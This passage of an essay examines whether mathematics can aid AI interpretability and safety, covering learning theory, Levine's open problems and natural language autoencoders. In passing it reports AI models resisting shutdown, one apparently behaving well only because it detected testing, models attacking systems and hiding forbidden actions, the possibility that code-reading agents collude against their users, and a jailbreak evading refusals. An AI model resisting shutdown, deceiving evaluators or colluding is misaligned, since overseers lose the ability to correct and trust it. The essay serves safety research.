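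In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples. The resulting noise can bring the two kinds of learning closer together. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* describes a proof that, near zero loss, stochastic gradient descent drifts towards flat minima. In the chain, the curvature across the line $b = 0$ is $2a^2$, which is smallest at the crossing, so this drift would lead to the crossing, where the posterior also concentrates.

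But the drift needs noise, because once the network fits labels that are exactly right, every example has a gradient of zero and the weights stop moving. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a similar distinction in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. The final distribution for each pattern is the same as without random batches if the labels have no noise, but with noisy labels it approximates a Boltzmann distribution. There, as in the distribution that the estimator samples, the probability of a setting falls exponentially with its loss. In neither case did the noise from random batches fundamentally change the order of the stages.

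In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late part of training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, for reasonable settings, the weights end up distributed locally like a Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which regions the weights can reach. They report supporting experiments on several models and datasets.

The adjustment matters for selection because if training cannot get from one solution to another, the second solution's smaller coefficient makes no difference. A local match with the posterior helps explain which of several nearby solutions training finds, but when the solutions are far apart, the result may depend mostly on where training started and the path it took.

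It may be easier to directly describe the path the weights take during training. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives equations for the average and spread of the weights when training steps are not very small. In a two-layer linear network, the equations matched the average loss over many training runs, including very noisy ones.

### Two tests of the link

Levine poses two problems that would test whether the coefficient has the role the theory suggests. The first is to determine whether the simplest solution is also one that people can read from the weights.

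**MAIS-06, whether geometric simplicity forces a legible mechanism.** A network adds numbers modulo an odd number $p$, using $H \ge 2p - 1$ hidden neurons:

$$f_w(a, b) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} V_j\,\big(u'_j(a) + u''_j(b)\big)^2$$

Each neuron looks up one number for $a$ and one for $b$, adds them, squares the sum and multiplies a vector $V_j$ by the result. The output has $p$ coordinates, which should be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Squaring produces the products of sines and cosines that the Fourier algorithm needs, so the network can fit the table exactly with neurons that each use a single frequency. Given a fixed ball of weights that contains such a fit, the problem is to prove or refute that every exact fit in the ball that has the smallest local coefficient uses one frequency per neuron, apart from neurons that contribute nothing.

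The first interesting case has $p = 5$ and nine neurons. It has 135 weights, but the exact algorithm for arbitrary polynomials handles only two variables. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds at singular points of a related kind of network. Upper bounds could help refute the claim by showing that some fit without the Fourier structure has a very small coefficient. Proving the claim would also require lower bounds for all such fits.

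Even a proof would not show that gradient descent finds the simplest fit. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies training on a closely related task. It shows that gradient descent with very small steps almost never gets permanently stuck at a saddle point.

**MAIS-07, opposing staircases.** The second problem is to determine whether a deep linear network, whose path of training we know exactly, becomes more complex in steps as its loss falls in steps. The local coefficient measures complexity, but it is defined only at a minimum. Near a saddle, some directions lead to a lower loss, so the volume of weights whose loss is at most slightly above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as that margin does. Solving the problem requires finding the right replacement for the coefficient at each saddle, calculating it, and proving or refuting that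 it rises from one plateau to the next.

Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent that describes how the volume of nearby weights with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below, scales with $\varepsilon$. In a network with two matrices, this exponent is 1 at every saddle, so it does not increase from one saddle to the next. Near a saddle, a pattern that the network has not yet learned changes the loss by about $-s\,uv$, and the area where $|uv| \le \varepsilon$ is of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The patterns already learned can remove the logarithm but don't change the exponent. Levine also proposes running the sampling estimator along a simulated staircase, since it returns a number at any setting of the weights.

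MAIS-06, MAIS-07 and MAIS-08 all appear to be unsolved in print as of early December 2026.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues approach training in a different way. They see five lines of evidence that learning mechanics, their proposed theory of the training process, is emerging:

- Researchers can solve some simplified cases exactly, starting with the deep linear network.
- Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, such as infinite width.
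- Simple laws describe some overall measurements. For example, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, computation or weights.
- Researchers can work out the effects of training settings. For instance, doubling both the step size and the batch size while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.
- Different networks often behave in similar ways and learn similar representations.

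The scale of a network's output can determine whether training recovers the structure of its target. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a smaller network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

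One of the laws gives a value for the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction. When researchers train a typical network on all the data at once with step size $\eta$, the sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays close to that value.

We can find the threshold from a loss with a single weight, $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the threshold is 20. If $h = 19$, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.9 and the oscillation dies out, but if $h = 21$, the factor is −1.1 and the oscillation grows. In a real network, growing oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, which brings the sharpness back down. Researchers understand this fairly well, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. They also can't reliably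 predict the exponents of the power laws for the loss in advance.

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. Compact proofs often become useless because they have to allow for the possibility that all errors point the same way. A theory of averages avoids this problem, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee that made the proofs attractive. A model can still have rare and serious failures even when the theory predicts its average loss accurately.

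For the coin game, the more immediate difficulty is choosing what to average. When the coin is always on the right, "move right" and "go to the coin" have the same training loss, so no law about that loss can distinguish them. MAIS-08 requires a different average, the share of trained networks that walk away from the coin.

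## Whether mathematics is the right kind of understanding

A theory of training can predict a model's average loss, and a proof can cover every input to a very small model. Both are mathematical, but they are useful for different things. When people claim that an understanding of language models has to be largely mathematical, they can mean any of these:

- In the strong version, we need theorems about the model that people will actually use, such as a proof that it never gives a certain kind of answer.
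- In the middle version, we need exact definitions and quantitative laws, which experiments can then test.
- In the weak version, we need mathematical tools within an experimental science.

Few people defend the strong version outright. Tsimerman, who wants to apply the verification methods of mathematics to AI, probably comes closest. The Alignment Research Center would accept an estimate that later evidence can overturn, rather than requiring a proof.

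Simon and colleagues hold the middle position. They want their theory of training to make unambiguous quantitative statements, and expect the field to develop more like a science than a branch of mathematics.

Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is closer to the weak version. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Nanda said that no approach to safety, including interpretability, can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Newcomers to the field need basic linear algebra and good intuition, but not the skills of a mathematical olympiad contestant.

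Few people dispute the weak version, since even a linear probe is linear algebra. The strong version isn't achievable yet, because the theorems that cover every input apply only to tiny models. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much exact definitions and laws can help us understand large models.

### A physics and a biology of networks

Nanda compares training to evolution. Both make many small changes that improve performance, and neither favours results that people can understand. Biologists still learn a lot about organisms through experiments, although they have few laws as elegant as those of physics. Nanda wants interpretability researchers to study AI in the same way.

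Simon and colleagues agree, and propose learning mechanics as the corresponding physics. They compare a model moving through the space of possible weights to an object moving through physical space, with gradients in place of force fields. They also compare a deep linear network to the hydrogen atom, since both are simple enough to solve exactly, and an infinitely wide network to a gas with infinitely many molecules.

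The networks that add numbers modulo 113 show how the two fields could divide the work. A "biologist" finds which frequencies one of these networks uses, while a "physicist" tries to predict how many frequencies such networks use and how long they take to learn them.

Simon and colleagues argue that the complexity of networks doesn't rule out a theory, because a theory should leave most things out. A map at the full scale of the world would be useless. They also argue that theory matters, because simple laws already help engineers decide how to allocate computing power. Engineers can also tune some training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

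They expect their theory to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". An engineer who wants to train models efficiently can reasonably accept this limitation, but it is more serious for safety, because somebody who plants a secret behaviour in a model is handcrafting a special case.

### Mathematics that became useful later

Another argument for theory is that mathematical abstractions often turn out to be useful far beyond the problems that led to them. Algebraic topology, for example, grew out of intuitions about holes in shapes. Take a triangle with corners $A$, $B$ and $C$, and define the boundary of the edge from $A$ to $B$ as $B - A$. The boundaries of the three edges add up to

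$$(B - A) + (C - B) + (A - C) = 0,$$

so the edges form a closed loop. If the triangle is hollow, the loop surrounds a hole. If we fill in the triangle, the loop becomes the boundary of the filled region and no longer counts as a hole.

A computer can do this tedious bookkeeping even for shapes in thousands of dimensions, which nobody can picture. It distinguishes a disc, which has no holes of this kind, from a torus, which has two independent ones. Researchers found both shapes in networks trained on modular addition.

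Lie groups, the more famous example, are groups whose elements vary continuously, such as the rotations of a sphere. Pure mathematicians developed much of the theory without physics in mind. In the early 1960s, physicists noticed that nine particles fitted into a ten-dimensional representation of the Lie group SU(3), with one place left over. Experimenters found the missing particle in 1964. On a much smaller scale, Jeong and colleagues used the representations of a finite group to predict exactly how many test pairs a network would get right.

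We remember these examples because they worked, and they don't show that language models are regular enough for this kind of theory. Unlike the laws of nature, the designs companies use for their models keep changing, so a theorem about one design may be out of date by the time somebody proves it. AI can help with the proofs, but somebody still has to find the right abstractions.

### Defining what a word means

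Exact definitions may be impossible for some of the words we most want to use about models, such as "harmful" or "deceptive". Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, try to define concepts relative to a particular user. They assume that the user can give every object $z$ a score $c_w(z)$ for how well the word $w$ applies to it. The meaning of the word is then the set of transformations that always raise this score:

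$$G_w = \{\, g : c_w(z) < c_w(g(z)) \text{ for every } z \,\}$$

A model uses the word in the same way as the user if these transformations also raise the model's score for it. For example, enlarging an apple should raise the model's score for "size". The model and the user only have to match in the direction of change, not in any number.

Barbiero and colleagues add two requirements for an interpretable model. The concepts must completely determine the output, and the model must combine them in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the second requirement even if every condition is clear.

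This works well for "size", but less well for others. Nothing can make a perfectly round object rounder, so if the collection contains one, no transformation raises the score for "round" on every object. We could fix that by allowing ties at the top of the scale. "Harmful" is harder to fix, because adding detail makes instructions for a poison more harmful but can make first-aid instructions safer, so "adding detail" is not in the set of transformations that raise the score on every object. We would also have to decide whose scores to use. Barbiero and colleagues accept that different users lead to different theories, much as different postulates lead to different geometries.

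Working without exact definitions also causes problems. Nanda describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome. The edit had added a signal for Rome strong enough to override Paris, though it looked as if the researchers had replaced a fact. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, such a model could also answer "Rome".

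This model has "forgotten" Paris if forgetting means giving a different answer to the usual questions, but not if it means that nobody can easily recover the old answer. The difference matters to a company that wants to remove knowledge of bioweapons from a model before releasing its weights, because people who have the weights can often recover knowledge that was only suppressed.

### Messy networks and clean ones

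Even with exact definitions, a model may be too irregular for a short description. Nanda believes models are messy in this way. Cammarata argues the opposite, as a working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Many researchers blamed superposition, but Cammarata blames the model's design and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

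"Easy to interpret" is a risky standard, because in the experiments with sparse autoencoders, descriptions of random directions were almost as accurate as descriptions of learned ones. In addition, Cammarata's main example is an image model, although the essay extends the claim to language models with up to trillions of weights.

If Cammarata is right, that is good news for interpretability but not necessarily for mathematics. Cammarata wants researchers to look directly at neurons and circuits and run many experiments on them with the help of AI agents. Mathematics would be more useful if the individual parts were messy but their combined behavior were regular, as in a gas. It would also be useful if each part were readable but there were too many to put together by eye.

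### Theorems about idealised attention

Mathematicians can prove much more about transformers if they leave out most of what a model learns. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) did this in *A mathematical perspective on transformers*. They treat each token as a point $x_i$ on a sphere and replace the sequence of layers with continuous time. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, every token attends to every other, and there is no feed-forward step:

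$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}x_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_m e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_m}}$$

Here $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the motion that would take the point off the sphere, and $\beta \ge 0$ sets how strongly attention is weighted toward similar tokens. If all the points start inside one half of the sphere, they converge to a single point.

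We can check this for two tokens with $\beta = 0$. Each moves towards the other at half the sine of the angle $\theta$ between them, so

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sin\theta, \qquad \tan\frac{\theta(t)}{2} = e^{-t}\tan\frac{\theta(0)}{2}.$$

Two tokens that start 90 degrees apart are about 40 degrees apart at time 1 and 6 degrees apart at time 3.

The theorem helps us understand the architecture. Attention of this kind makes tokens more alike, so something else in a working model must keep them apart, such as the learned matrices, the feed-forward steps or the limited number of layers. But the equation contains no trained weights, so the theorem is the same for a model trained on recipes and one trained on legal contracts, and it can't explain what either model learned from its training data.

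### What the laboratories chose

In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now test their methods on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for real safety problems. They start with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's chain of thought, and develop new ones only when those fail.

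Simple methods had already worked well. Nanda described to Wiblin a case in which models resisted being shut down while solving a set of mathematics problems. A colleague read their reasoning and found that they were only trying to finish the problems. The models stopped resisting when told in the prompt that allowing the shutdown was more important. In another case, probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when a jailbreak had got past the model's refusals. A monitor that uses a second language model could cost a hundred times as much to run as the probes.

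A third example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misalignment score was 0%, but researchers suspected it behaved well because it had detected that it was being tested. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the score rose to 8% when they subtracted a vector for test awareness from the model's activations.

None of these results needed a theorem. But whether 8% is closer to the truth than 0% depends on whether the vector changed only the model's belief about being tested. A steering vector can have side effects, as when adding the wrong vector for grammatical number also changed the tense. With an exact definition of a feature, researchers would at least know what to measure.

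*Balancing Rigor and Utility* mostly supports the pragmatic approach, but objects that the approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task no longer tracks the real goal. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision* objected that the most important discoveries are hard to plan for. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them.

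Much of the pragmatic work also requires less than a safety guarantee would. Researchers need evidence about only one situation to explain why a model misbehaved once. The lack of a general theory would matter most if they tried to show that a model will never misbehave, because they would need to know something about every situation.

Anthropic has made a similar change. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding models' mechanisms, in line with the brain scan Amodei had hoped for. Over the past year it has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

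Lindsey gives two pressing reasons why overseers need ways to inspect activations directly. First, models can now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Second, models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has been easier.

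These decisions are only weak evidence against mathematics. A team that needs working tools in 18 months would be unwise to wait for a general theory, even if it expected one eventually. The decisions do show that two of the best-placed teams don't expect full explanations soon enough to rely on them.

### From an activation to a sentence and back

The main new tool at Anthropic is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026). It uses two copies of the model under study to rewrite an activation as English text, rather than as the list of numbers a sparse autoencoder produces.

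The first copy, the verbaliser $V$, receives a fixed prompt with the activation $h$ inserted in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only this text and tries to work out the activation. Training minimises the average error of the round trip:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to better reconstructions get higher rewards.

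The researchers couldn't start this training with plain copies of the model, because the verbaliser produced nonsense. They first trained both copies on summaries of texts that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written. The round trip explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this preparation, and 60–80% after the main training.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true. Suppose a verbaliser describes the toy model's activation for "keys near table" as "the subject is singular", and the one for "key near table" as "the subject is plural". If the reconstructor has learned the same reversed code, the round trip is perfect. In general, if $\pi$ is any one-to-one relabelling of texts, then

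$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)),$$

so a verbaliser that writes $\pi(V(h))$, paired with a reconstructor that first undoes $\pi$, has exactly the same loss. Dictionary learning has a similar problem, since many different dictionaries can fit the same activations.

The verbaliser's words keep their usual meanings because of its initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

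### How researchers check the translations

One check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in this description to fit "mouse" instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common choices.

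This worked only about half the time. A more direct test, replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, did not change the rhyme at all in this model.

Another experiment avoids the possibility that the vector just makes a word more likely. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not specify which number to choose. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

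The most important use is to find beliefs that a model doesn't mention. Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this belief. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and usually less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Steering the model towards this belief also made mentions of testing more frequent, and steering it away made them less frequent.

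In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions revealed awareness of testing in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in its own output. But in a test where the model could blackmail somebody, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model openly expressed. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and probably missed the relevant part. They warn that the percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how strongly a model believes anything.

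Independent evidence sometimes settles the matter. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for a cause and found faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's answer. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum beforehand, and an attribution graph, a more mechanistic method, supported this hypothesis.

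### Why the translations are not a primary defence

Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, for instance, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Descriptions are more reliable about general themes and about claims that recur over several tokens.

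The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more training may not reduce it. The verbaliser is itself a large language model that nobody fully understands. It could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, which is much harder for a linear probe. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

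Another obstacle is the amount of text that must be generated. Each token of a transcript needs about 500 tokens of description, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens leads to 5 million tokens of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in contained millions of tokens, and describing every activation in a transcript of 2 million tokens would take a billion tokens.

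### Identifying an activation without describing it

Asking what a successful round trip proves raises mathematical questions again. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that it shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Such a text can still describe the activation wrongly, as the reversed code does.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes this distinction precise. Let $A(h)$ be the set of all accounts that are true of an activation $h$. This set always includes empty statements such as "the model is processing text", so truth alone is not enough. If an account $c$ is true of a fraction $\mu(c)$ of all activations, its informativeness is

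$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c).$$

An account that is true of every activation has 0 bits of information, one that is true of half of them has 1 bit, and one that is true of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. A good explanation is an account in $A(h)$ with as much information as possible.

Training compares a reconstruction with one activation but never a true account with a false one. Denamganaï therefore predicted that the descriptions would identify the right activation well but would be poor at separating true accounts from similar false ones. The experiment used one publicly released autoencoder. Its reconstructor turned each candidate account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closer to the real activation was selected.

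The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won 60.2% of the time against versions of itself with one claim made false, where guessing would give 50%. The sample size was 35 and the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this second result is compatible with guessing.

A calculation shows why the two tests can give such different results. Suppose the theme of a text contributes 3 to an activation along one direction, and a detail contributes 0.3 along another. The activation is (3, 0.3, 0), and a description with the wrong detail leads to (3, 0, 0.3). After scaling both vectors to length one, the squared distance between them is about 0.02. A different theme, in a perpendicular direction, would give a squared distance of about 2, a hundred times as much. A reconstructor that makes fairly large errors can therefore still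 recover the theme but may easily miss the detail.

The experiment is limited because it treats the verbaliser's original description as true, although such descriptions often contain false claims, and because it tests only one autoencoder on a small number of examples. In their own autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

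*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim by a verbaliser separately, on whether it is true of the text and whether it is grounded in the activation. A claim can be true but ungrounded, as when a verbaliser recognises that a text is about a dynasty and correctly guesses that it mentions a king, even though the activation contains no information about a king. The researchers built artificial stories and marketplaces from templates and tracked which details an activation could contain, so that they would know the answers in advance.

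Validating these tools therefore raises the same questions as sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction do. We need to know when the loss has only one solution, apart from harmless differences in wording, and which tests a false explanation would fail. Answering these questions requires exact definitions and theorems about training objectives, as in the middle version of the claim, but not a proof about the deployed model.

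Denamganaï suggests adding a term to the training loss that rewards descriptions for separating true accounts from false ones. This requires knowing which accounts are true. Researchers can check claims about a conversation against the transcript, but they have no such record for claims about what a model is planning, which matter most for safety.

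## Whether mathematicians should take up these problems

Most of the definitions and theorems that interpretability needs do not exist yet, and some mathematicians are asking their colleagues to supply them. Their case has four premises:

1. The problems matter for the safe use of AI.
2. People can state them exactly.
3. Mathematicians have the right skills for them.
4. Mathematicians' effort would do some good that would not have come about just as soon without it.

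All four premises have to be true of the same problems, so the argument fails if the important problems are all vague. The second and fourth premises are also in tension, because AI can try to solve a problem once somebody has stated it exactly.

### The civic mathematician

Levine describes three attitudes mathematicians can take towards AI. "Artisanal" mathematicians do mathematics by and for people, and value a theorem for its beauty and the understanding it brings. "Industrial" mathematicians use AI to find proofs, often in a form that a computer can check. "Civic" mathematicians ask which theorems would help people outside mathematics, especially by helping humanity steer its own technology. One person can combine all three. Levine distinguishes the civic attitude from ordinary applied mathematics because solving an engineering problem may not benefit humanity, while a civic mathematician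 looks for the problems whose solutions would benefit humanity most.

Levine stresses the danger of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of the world without any sudden disaster. A firm that lets a trading program make its decisions may outperform its rivals even if nobody knows why the program makes money. The rivals then have to delegate too. As companies, governments and armies come to consist mostly of AI agents, their goals may drift away from what people value.

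Mathematicians could help at several points. Levine divides building an AI system into five stages: defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, and training, testing and deploying the system. Machine learning researchers concentrate on training and testing, while the first two stages depend on other fields. For example, a company may want a recommendation system to benefit its users but measure only how long they stay on the site. Content that makes people angry or addicted can then score well.

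Levine's invitation to mathematicians poses eight problems, in four groups of fields:

| Field | Question about AI | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and game theory | When do AI agents cooperate? | MAIS-01 |
| Probability and causality | What do an agent's choices reveal about its beliefs? | MAIS-02 |
| Algebra | What is a learned feature? | MAIS-03 to MAIS-05 |
| Analysis and geometry | Which solution does training find? | MAIS-06 to MAIS-08 |

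The full list is in the MAIS ("Math for AI Safety") repository, a public collection of open problems, research agendas and unpublished manuscripts. Anyone can submit solutions, corrections or new problems. A separate collection, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, records machine-checked proofs and includes verdicts on submitted solutions.

Existing work gives some support to the third premise. Researchers used representation theory to predict exactly how many test pairs one network would get right, and the learning coefficient comes from algebraic geometry. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes for a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Williamson (2026) writes that the ideas behind modern AI are comparatively easy for mathematicians to grasp and lead to many interesting open questions. But Nanda's advice that newcomers to interpretability need only basic linear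 algebra suggests that much of the useful work doesn't require a mathematician.

### From a vague question to an exact one

MAIS-01 shows how a loose question about safety can be made precise. AI agents are starting to do business with one another and may be able to read one another's code. The question is when this leads them to cooperate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose both players are copies of FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. The two copies seem to be stuck, because each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

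In fact they cooperate. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "both copies cooperate", and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If $\varphi$ has a proof, each copy will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, so $\varphi$ is true. PA can itself prove this implication. Löb's theorem then applies:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA} \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \quad\text{then}\quad \mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi.$$

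So PA proves that both copies cooperate. If everything PA proves about what these programs do is true, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

A practical program can't search forever, so Critch studied a version that looks only at proofs of up to $k$ symbols. Two copies of it cooperate once $k$ is large enough. MAIS-01 is the problem of finding how large $k$ must be. More precisely, the problem is to bound the length of the shortest proof of $\varphi$ when PA or a similar system proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ in $n$ symbols. A good bound would show how much searching two agents must do before they can rely on each other. It would also matter for safety, because agents that can read one another's code could use the same reasoning to collude against the people they work for.

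### If AI solves the problems first

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, to measure how quickly AI is changing mathematics. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. On 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal models.

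If problems kept being solved at this rate, 68% of those remaining would still be open after each half-year. Half would be solved in about eleven months, and only $0.68^{10}$, or about 2%, would still be open after five years, roughly the length of a doctorate. The rate won't stay constant, since the easiest problems tend to be solved first and the models keep improving. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who wants mathematicians to study AI, expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years and has stopped taking graduate students. The calculation, though rough, helps to explain that decision.

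Solutions have also become cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 open problems, from a model that had worked on about 4,000. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and 27% solved special cases. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, one attempt at each of the eight problems in the table would cost less than $10,000.

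MAIS-03 to MAIS-08 still appeared to be open in early December. This doesn't show that AI can't solve them, since we don't know how hard anyone has tried. A mathematician who plans to contribute only proofs may therefore have little to add.

A common reply is that people will still choose the definitions and the questions. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Deng, who won a Fields Medal in the same year as Tsimerman. Deng expects mathematicians to come up with new theories while AI handles technical details. Tsimerman doubts this. People used to say that AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would manage contest problems but never research. Burnham, who studies AI's abilities at the research group Epoch AI, thinks the evidence so far fits either view.

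Levine's own project favours Tsimerman's view. In July 2026, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems overnight while Levine slept. Levine then asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check that each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for the repository's main list.

While checking the problem that became MAIS-01, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded version of Löb's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a machine-checked proof. AI also proposed many of the questions and judged their relevance. Levine chose the overall structure of the invitation and extensively edited the text.

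AI can do this work, but that doesn't necessarily mean people should leave it to AI. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven (2026) argue that people must remain responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and vouching for its correctness.

Safety is another reason. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. There is no sign that it misled Levine, but a model used for such an audit could reject the problems whose solutions would expose models like itself. A computer can check a proof line by line, but we have no similar check for whether a theorem is the one we need. If we leave that judgement to the systems we are trying to assess, we have to trust them before we have finished assessing them.

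Even in pure mathematics, finding the right statement takes work. Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated ambiguously (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In OpenAI's release, 42% of the results came with a complete machine-checked proof, but according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed four days after the release that the formal statements matched the original problems.

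### Assurance and understanding

Another question is what we want the theorems for. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics when they use famous problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding and a proxy for it. They do not call on mathematicians to study neural networks or work on AI safety, so the declaration is not an endorsement of Levine's programme.

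Its distinction between solving and understanding is still useful here, because people want both from a theory of AI. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians could help prove that systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways, and that the stakes require "a very high level of assurance". For assurance, a correct proof of the right statement is enough, even if nobody can follow it. If an AI produced a million-line proof that an agent can never call a certain function without permission, we would have to understand the statement, but a computer could check the proof.

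Such a proof would do little to explain why the agent behaves as it does. It might not help engineers adapt the result to the next model or notice a related danger that the theorem doesn't cover. Mathematicians who want people to understand AI would therefore still have work to do after AI had proved the theorems.

Mathematicians might also find it hard to keep a field going if AI gets all the answers first. Understanding AI recalls that as a young mathematician, Thurston quickly proved many striking theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers). But Thurston did much less to communicate the ideas behind them, and other mathematicians left the field. Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more hopeful. Litt thinks that if we had a library of every proof, with guides who could explain them, mathematicians would be excited and start asking questions at once.

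A flood of AI-written theorems might drive people out of interpretability, or good explanations might bring them in. If people left, we would be relying on AI systems we don't understand to explain others we don't understand. Levine worries about this kind of delegation.

### Tsimerman's move and its critics

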